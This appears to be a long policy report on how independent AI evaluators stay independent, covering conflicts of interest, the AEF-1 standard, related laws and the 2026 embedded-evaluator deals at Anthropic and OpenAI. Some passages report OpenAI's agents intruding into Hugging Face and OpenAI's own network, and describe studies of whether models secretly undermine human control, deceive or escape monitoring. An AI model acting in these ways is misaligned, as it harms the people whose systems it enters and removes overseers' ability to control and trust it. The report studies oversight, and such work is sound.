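Directors, investors and staff with shares lose something when a company stops a product, so lawmakers and companies increasingly look for overseers outside the company. In the White House accord, six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). But outside evaluators have no uniform rules, and NPR reports that they face potential conflicts of interest with the companies they assess. An outside evaluator may depend on a developer for income, access to its models or a future job.

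### Questions that can be checked

Independence means freedom from ties to the overseen party that could influence what an overseer examines, concludes or publishes. Nobody can observe this directly, but documents and interviews can answer narrower questions:

- Who chose the overseer, and who can dismiss her or decline to invite her back?
- Who pays her, and how much of her income comes from that payer?
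- Who decides which models, records and staff she can reach, and for how long?
- Who can delay, edit or block what she publishes?
- What ties does she have to the developer or its rivals, including past jobs, current shareholdings and jobs she hopes to get?

An overseer can be more independent in some respects than in others. In November 2026, METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic had invited METR and supplied internal data for about 11 weeks. Anthropic also redacted the report, which limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

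Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He also wrote "We redacted a lot", as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports, and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic redacted the details because they were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Those are good reasons, but readers can't tell whether a particular redaction was made to protect sensitive information or to hide something embarrassing.

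METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is weak evidence that METR could publish unwelcome findings. The report came out two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors may have been as pleased by rapid progress as other people were worried by it.

A developer can influence an evaluator without paying her by controlling access to its models. An evaluator who needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines independent evaluation by three conditions. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, to run and repeat the tests, and to keep assessing systems over time.

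A study of twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by governments' AI safety institutes found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but relied on others for computing power, data, funding or access to models, never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the study's definition, which counts such reliance as a loss of independence, but the cases show how it works in practice. For a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. There is no record of Kenya running the models itself. An institute in that position could design a revealing test and still need someone else's agreement to run it.

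### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants distinguish independence in fact, where nothing improper influences an overseer's judgement, from independence in appearance, where a reasonable and informed outsider would believe that nothing does. An engineer who left a developer last year and sold her shares may judge its models fairly, but few outsiders would trust her to. A professor with no ties to the developer looks independent, but may have admired its products for years. Experiments by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that his admiration could bias him as much as a past job would.

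Overseers can't certify that they are actually independent, because they may underestimate how far a role has biased them, as the agents did in Moore and colleagues' valuation experiments. Rules therefore mostly test whether overseers appear independent, based on whether they have ties that would worry an outsider.

METR tests for independence by having staff write down their potential conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes this test in a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). Its weakness is that METR's own staff answer for the outsider, and they are likely to think well of their colleagues. Publishing the full list would let real outsiders answer.

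The appearance of independence matters even when the overseer's judgement is sound. If the benefits manager asked a close friend to audit the fraud scores, the friend might do the work honestly and well. But the claimants whose payments the city suspended would still have good reason not to accept the result, and the city would probably have to pay for another audit.

### What seven laws and standards require

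Most rules on AI don't require an outside assessor. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions and found that 90 provide for self-assessment. Thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, and some of these offer a choice between the two. When governments do require independence, they tend to borrow the requirement from financial supervision or data protection.

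The table compares seven sets of rules. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists hiring and promotion decisions. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's rules apply to notified bodies, which are organisations that governments authorise to certify products.

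Three of the state measures concern independent verification organisations (IVOs) or other AI auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an IVO as a licensed, expert-led body that impartially assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose founding members include METR and the research institute RAND. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office has endorsed AEF-1's key provisions.

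| Rule | Test for the overseer | Does it require an audit? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 and its implementing rules | Excludes anyone who "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool. Also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either | Yes, no more than a year before the tool is used | In force; the city began enforcement in July 2023 |
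| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | No non-audit services "related to the matters audited" for 12 months before and after the audit; no more than ten consecutive years as auditor; no fees "contingent on the result of the audit" | Yes, at least once a year | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 31 | Independent of the provider, of other operators with "an economic interest" in the system, and of "any competitors of the provider" | Only for some high-risk systems | Rules for the bodies apply; duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
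| California, SB 813 | Must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to a state agency | No | Enacted; organisations need the designation by 2028 |
| California, AB 1405 | Must register with the state | No, it regulates the auditors | Enacted; registration by 2029 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An independent third party with qualified professionals | Yes, every year, for the largest AI developers | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
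| AEF-1 | The developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", who "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest" | No | Voluntary |

Of these laws, only New York's and the Digital Services Act require an outside audit and already apply in full, and neither targets the developers of the most capable models. Illinois will be the first of these jurisdictions to require outside audits of such developers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the Illinois law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish summaries.

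The AI Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess some biometric systems and some products that already required outside certification, such as certain medical devices. The developers of most other high-risk systems, including those used for hiring, credit and public benefits, assess the systems themselves. A fraud-scoring system like the one in the benefits office could therefore count as high-risk and still reach the market without an outside assessment.

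The rules also differ in how much they leave to judgement. Anyone with the relevant invoices can check whether a firm sold related services to a platform in the past 12 months. "Independence" in SB 813 gives more discretion to the state agency, which could reject an organisation whose ties aren't on any list, or approve one that a stricter agency would reject. A precise test is easier to enforce, but also easier to evade, because a firm can wait for the 12 months to pass.

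Connecticut has set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A bill in Ohio would license IVOs that demonstrate independence from the AI industry. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require licensed IVOs to assess large developers every six months.

### Protected employees, consultancies and government users

Suppose the city hires an in-house reviewer for the fraud scores and forbids the manager to dismiss her. The GDPR similarly bars an organisation from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job, or telling the officer how to do it. An employee with this protection still depends on the organisation for her pay, and it can make records harder for her to obtain. If the reviewer worked at a company and owned its shares, she would also lose money when a product was stopped, even if her job was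 safe.

New York's rules exclude this reviewer because she works for the employer that uses the tool. The Digital Services Act gives employees like her a role by requiring large platforms to have an internal compliance unit as well as an outside auditor. Platforms cannot remove the unit's head without the approval of their top management body. Using both makes sense because an employee can notice a fault between annual audits.

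A consultancy that evaluates a system and also sells other services to its developer is harder to classify. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. If a firm charges a developer $200,000 for an evaluation and $10 million a year for other work, a harsh report would put at risk annual income fifty times the evaluation fee.

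Under the Digital Services Act, the firm's eligibility would depend on its other work. A firm that gives a platform tax advice may audit how it handles illegal content, but a firm that advises on content moderation must wait a year. The risk to the $10 million is the same in both cases. The AI Act forbids notified bodies to do consultancy work that might conflict with their independence of judgement. New York's rules don't expressly mention other services, so the firm could probably audit a vendor's hiring tool while running its payroll. Under AEF-1, eligibility depends on whether $10 million amounts to financial control.

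The question of who counts as independent already arises, since Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. There is also some evidence that auditors face commercial pressure. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and Britain. Two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance, and ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts, so these numbers can't be used to estimate how common such concerns are.

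A government agency may have no financial tie to a developer but still depend on its product. The AI Act allows notified bodies to use the systems they assess when they need them for their own operations. It is stricter about biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, usually a data protection authority, does it instead of a commercial body.

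An agency's use of a system matters more to its independence when the system would be hard to give up. The Post Office had a great deal to lose by giving up Horizon, but a regulator that drafts routine letters with a chatbot could switch to another within weeks. A larger agency can also separate the office that runs a system from the office that judges it, though this achieves little if the same official is responsible for both.

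Officials can have private stakes too. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, received waivers from conflict-of-interest rules (Michigan Public, 2025). Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Dozens of Sacks's friends in the technology industry publicly defended him after a newspaper investigated his holdings. The rules in the table would not settle such a case, because they apply to auditors and evaluators, not to the officials who advise on what auditors should check.

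### The dispute over AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (December 2026) criticises AEF-1 clause by clause. In his invented example, an evaluator leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The father also invests in the company. While the evaluator is assessing the company, it offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

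#### Former and future employees

One question on the checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. A former OpenAI employee is credited on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the checklist for that report does not mention his recent job at OpenAI.

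The wording supports Bak-Coleman's narrow claim about the prompts, but AEF-1 also has a general clause that requires evaluators to disclose "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This clause clearly covers job talks with the company being evaluated, and it would also cover the invented evaluator's job offer and arguably his sister's shares. METR disclosed the talks with Anthropic, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own published disclosures as his evidence. In that case, either the general clause or METR's own policy made up for the gap in the checklist.

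A general clause still works less well than a specific question. An evaluator who has persuaded herself that an old job doesn't matter may omit it under a general clause, but she would have to lie to omit it if asked about her jobs in the past four years. The checklist could easily include questions about recent employers, past clients and job offers.

Other rules also have gaps like AEF-1's. New York's binding rules have nearly the same one, because they cover employment only "at any point during the bias audit". They permanently exclude an engineer who worked on the hiring tool, but an engineer from another team at the same vendor could audit it the day after leaving the company. The Digital Services Act's 12-month look-back covers services the audit firm sold, but not individual auditors' previous jobs.

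#### Rival developers

AEF-1's rule on control covers only the developer whose system is under evaluation. Bak-Coleman points out that OpenAI could therefore control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking that rule. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced it as one of its outside assessors.

This criticism is right on the wording he quotes. He acknowledges that another AEF-1 clause would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it. He also acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The AI Act is stricter because it requires notified bodies to be independent of the developer's competitors.

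If a developer's rival has a stake in the assessor, the conflict of interest would push the assessor to be too harsh rather than too lenient, which is the usual worry. If Anthropic did influence Goodfire, in which it has invested, Goodfire's report on OpenAI might be unfairly critical. A favourable report would be more believable than usual, because it would go against Anthropic's interest. A developer could also use such a tie to discredit a critical report.

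#### The hope of being invited back

Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest to answer with a better checklist. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 sets conditions for a specific evaluation, such as sufficient access and freedom to decide how to analyse and present the results. An evaluation can meet all of these conditions while the evaluator worries whether the developer will let her test its next model.

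Every evaluator who wants to continue worries that the developer will withdraw access, so readers would learn nothing about a particular evaluator if it disclosed this worry. The worry would matter less if evaluators had a right to access that developers could not withdraw.

Disclosure also has limits for the other conflicts, as the coin-jar experiment showed. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a template that would at least put the relevant facts in one place, including the auditor's identity, the available resources and how the audit's integrity was protected. A regulator with such a card can reject an auditor before the work starts.

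### Donors with holdings in AI companies

In his first post, Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI safety. One of his examples is the head of Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity linked to the movement. Guidelight is a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which had twelve member organisations by late November 2026.

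He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that assess oil companies. The comparison is an effective reply to anyone who thinks nonprofit status is enough to make an overseer independent. But his evidence shows only that ties exist, and he gives no example of a donor changing an assessment. He says his argument is about structure and public trust, not individual intentions, so it is about independence in appearance.

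A donation can protect an evaluator from the developer's influence but not from the donor's, because the donor can decline to renew it. Adan and colleagues count philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls for the funded period, but treat free use of a provider's computers as only partial control because the provider can withdraw it. By that measure, METR is better off with donations than with fees from Anthropic.

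A donor's shares in a developer could soften an evaluator's report only if the donor cared about their price and the evaluator feared losing his support. Suppose he owns $1 billion of the shares and a critical report would lower their price by 1%. He would lose $10 million, which might exceed his annual grant to the evaluator. That would give him a strong financial motive to want a softer report. But many people who fund AI safety do so because they think AI could be catastrophic, and such a donor might be more disappointed by a reassuring report than by a loss of $10 million.

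The donor's beliefs may therefore be a bigger problem than his shares. An organisation that raises money by warning about catastrophes has a stake in finding signs of them, and may pay less attention to everyday harms such as wrongful benefit suspensions. Kalkar and colleagues warn of capture by ideology as well as by industry, and want IVOs to examine ordinary uses of AI too. Their organisations include a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they might benefit if lawmakers took their advice.

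None of the tests in the table clearly covers a donor's holdings. New York's rules concern the auditor's own financial interests. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts might cover those stakes, but evaluators may not know what their donors own. Requiring large donors to declare their AI holdings would solve that problem with little extra work. Researchers could test whether the holdings matter by comparing how evaluators with different funders judge the same model.

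### Whether people without ties can do the job

The main reply to critics such as Bak-Coleman is that strict rules would exclude the people who know enough to judge. Koivula and Tlaie, who want assessors to be more independent, expect some of the necessary technical talent to come from AI companies. Miles Brundage led policy research at OpenAI and now heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI developers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists both conflicts of interest and the need for skill and information among the main difficulties in deciding who should develop tests.

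A long exclusion period would be a particular problem in a young field. A 48-month period ending on the date of Bak-Coleman's second post would start on 3 December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Barring evaluators who had worked for a developer during that time would rule out everyone with inside experience of building the current generation of models. *PNAS* uses its 48-month period only for disclosure, so the period doesn't exclude anyone.

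However, this reply justifies only ties that bring knowledge. An evaluator learns from a past job at a developer how its models work and where its staff might overlook a fault, but she learns nothing about models from unsold shares, a pending job offer or a donor's investments. A rule could therefore admit former employees but require them to sell their shares and stop job talks during an assessment. Selling may take time because employees of private companies often can't sell whenever they like. Until they sell, they could work on other developers' models, but only if the rule also dealt with ties to competitors.

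Experts with conflicts of interest can also advise without making the final decision. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with a relevant industry tie discuss a treatment guideline but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. Similarly, former employees on an evaluation team could suggest where to look, while colleagues without ties write the conclusions. This arrangement is weaker if only the insider understands the evidence, because the people who decide must then rely on her account of it.

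Outsiders may have the skill to evaluate a system but lack access to it. *Independent evaluations*, part of a report on AI accountability by the NTIA, a United States government agency, cites a submission from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The Center argued that internal evaluations are necessary when a developer cannot easily or securely give outsiders enough access. That is a reason to have internal evaluations, but it should not become a permanent one, because developers have some control over how difficult access is.

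According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind staff wrote of one recent pilot that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts stops a developer from preparing its model for them. But unless a law gives evaluators a right of access, the developer still decides whether to take part, so even a skilled evaluator with no other ties to the developer needs its permission.

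## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each invited outside evaluators to work inside the company, with access to some of its models, documents and staff. No law required this, so the companies could choose these embedded evaluators and negotiate separate terms with each. Enough of the terms are now public to compare them with what the two chief executives had promised.

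### The September promises

Dario Amodei made the first promise on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". Evaluators need access to find things out and editorial independence to tell the public what they found.

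On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard, published an open letter with more detailed demands. More than 100 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) by then, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the number later passed 200. They asked for at least five things:

- Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes their pay depend on what they find.
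- Variety: each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Transparency: evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
- Protection: the company does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding continues.
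- Access: evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

Many of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations, including the chief executive of Transluce, which later signed an agreement with OpenAI. They would benefit from wide access and secure funding, so the letter is partly a bargaining position. Its request that companies not retaliate against evaluators leaves out the employees who talk to them.

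### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. OpenAI first planned to have them on site for two days, but they spent six days there over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original plan, they would have written their report without those transcripts.

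Six days was also far too short for the three investigators to read the material themselves. According to Mother Jones, they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators could give the public an outside account of the attack but could not personally check all the evidence behind it.

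OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

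This is the clearest evidence that evaluators can feel pressure without being paid. The investigators said openly that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders. That aim is public-spirited, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

In June, a month before the intrusion, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under tighter restrictions. The work was covered by a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). These terms were so restrictive that almost any agreement reached in the autumn would have been an improvement.

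### The argument over publication

As of 5 October, about three weeks after the promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. They said the companies feared that evaluators would take valuable information to rivals. One of the two people said the companies were considering having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once.

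By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report of its demands did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

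Reuters relied on unnamed sources, but Anthropic's reply confirmed part of their account. A right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control, which Amodei had said evaluators should be free of. Anthropic justified this by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship. An inexperienced evaluator may misread a test, but Anthropic could publish a reply to a mistaken report without having the power to block it.

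### Anthropic's three evaluators

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day the Forum published its letter. It chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty will assess whether models behave as intended, test their safeguards, and try to make them misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

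AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. Accenture also has a larger commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude to help clients use it. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, helps to sell.

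This arrangement appears to fail the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the developer. It could still pass the test Anthropic set in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so it could probably survive the loss of Anthropic's business, but it might still prefer not to upset a valuable partner.

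METR's agreement with Anthropic comes much closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

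Anthropic puts its evaluators in three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. The middle tier receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after which Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

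SecureBio therefore has to write its review while Anthropic is deciding whether to move it up to a higher tier of access. SecureBio may ignore this completely, but a critical review could keep it from getting access that a mild one would earn. Anthropic could remove the incentive to be mild by announcing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up.

It is too early to know how narrow METR's redactions will be in practice. Its November assessment of how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up came from a separate project with looser rules, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended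 on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These are Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that examines how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models.

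Apollo Research has the most detailed assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or in OpenAI's own use of them, and whether anyone would notice. If the six work full time, they will have about 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators.

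*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo's two planned reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored an alert, Apollo would have to find the alert in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the story. This stops one person's faulty memory from becoming a published finding, but it also gives the company some control over evidence against it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

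Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organisation takes no payment, and that OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids it to publish results about such models. This restriction is serious because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger in another internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which will receive the full report, but not Hugging Face or the public.

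METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitoring may have missed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to fix faults, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence. But if it helps to repair a model and then assesses that model, it will be judging its own work. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a firm that did such work for a large platform would have to wait a year before auditing it.

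The table sets out the terms as the companies and evaluators have described them.

| Evaluator | Payment | Scope | Access to staff and documents | Approval of its personnel | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Model behaviour and safeguards | Anthropic announced access "comparable to an employee's", but in October it was more limited than METR's | Unclear | More limited rights than METR's |
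| METR, at Anthropic | None; METR uses its own funds | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | Unclear | METR decides; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Unclear | Whether models undermine control and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data and records; staff on an approved list | Unclear | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI can request redactions and must confirm some staff accounts |
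| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Unclear | Monitoring and repairing models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
| METR, at OpenAI | None, under METR's general policy | One large training run; a test of monitoring may follow | Model versions and records from that run | Unclear | METR publishes after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
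| Transluce, at OpenAI | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves each person | Transluce, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

Evidently neither company barred whole organisations from assessing two developers at once, since METR works inside both. Such a ban would have made the companies harder to compare. Keeping the two METR teams separate would protect trade secrets with much less of a downside.

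### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics argue that OpenAI's terms fall far short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. She also said that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts the team, Apollo must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

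The lack of access to Slack matters because early warnings about the agents did not reach OpenAI's leaders in the summer. Employees' messages are one of the most likely places to find such warnings, which formal test results and safety documents would probably not include.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the evaluators investigate and that it gave each of them different terms. It also found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine discloses in the article that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

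OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI wrote that the evaluators have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

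The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable too. Every extra account that can reach an unreleased model is another way to steal it, and OpenAI's own agents had recently broken into its network. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible. In its letter, the Forum also accepts redactions for security and intellectual property, so the dispute is mostly about how broadly to interpret these reasons and who decides. Reuters reports that evaluators sometimes need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk.

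OpenAI may also worry that a critical assessment could become evidence in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, alleging that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The Post Office had a similar reason to avoid a review of Horizon in 2010. OpenAI has gone ahead with its assessments despite the lawsuit, but the legal risk gives it a motive, apart from protecting trade secrets, to keep their scope narrow.

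OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it received. Mowshowitz, one of the critics, is nevertheless glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible evaluators. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The accord doesn't say how outside assessments should work, so it is much easier to satisfy than the pledge.

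OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. That assessment should make it clearer whether the current arrangement is a first phase or a retreat. If the new terms still exclude internal messages and results about internal models, it will be hard to attribute the limits to inexperience.

### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October, while the companies were negotiating with evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigators. The researchers call the dismissals a punishment, while SecurityWeek quotes OpenAI as saying the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

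Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who helps an outside investigator may have to discuss sensitive information, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and how OpenAI treated similar cases. Korbak now has a dispute with his former employer, so his criticism of the November agreements is not neutral either. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

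The dismissals could also discourage staff from talking to the new evaluators. An OpenAI employee who is not on Apollo's list knows that if she approaches Apollo, the company will hear about it before she can explain the problem. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR, which should make speaking up feel safer, but employees will more readily believe that it is safe once a colleague has told METR something embarrassing to the company and kept her job.

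### What evaluators can stop

These agreements let evaluators inspect systems, test them and, within limits, publish what they find. The companies still decide whether to pause training or withhold a model. When Anthropic announced Faculty's role, it wrote, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility." An embedded evaluator can therefore reduce harm only by persuading someone with the power to intervene.

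Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside large banks. But bank examiners work for regulators that can legally force a bank to change what it does, and METR has no such power. Another difference, raised by the security consultant Jacob Krell in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, is that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. He argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A team of six could still check particular claims thoroughly if it chose them well.

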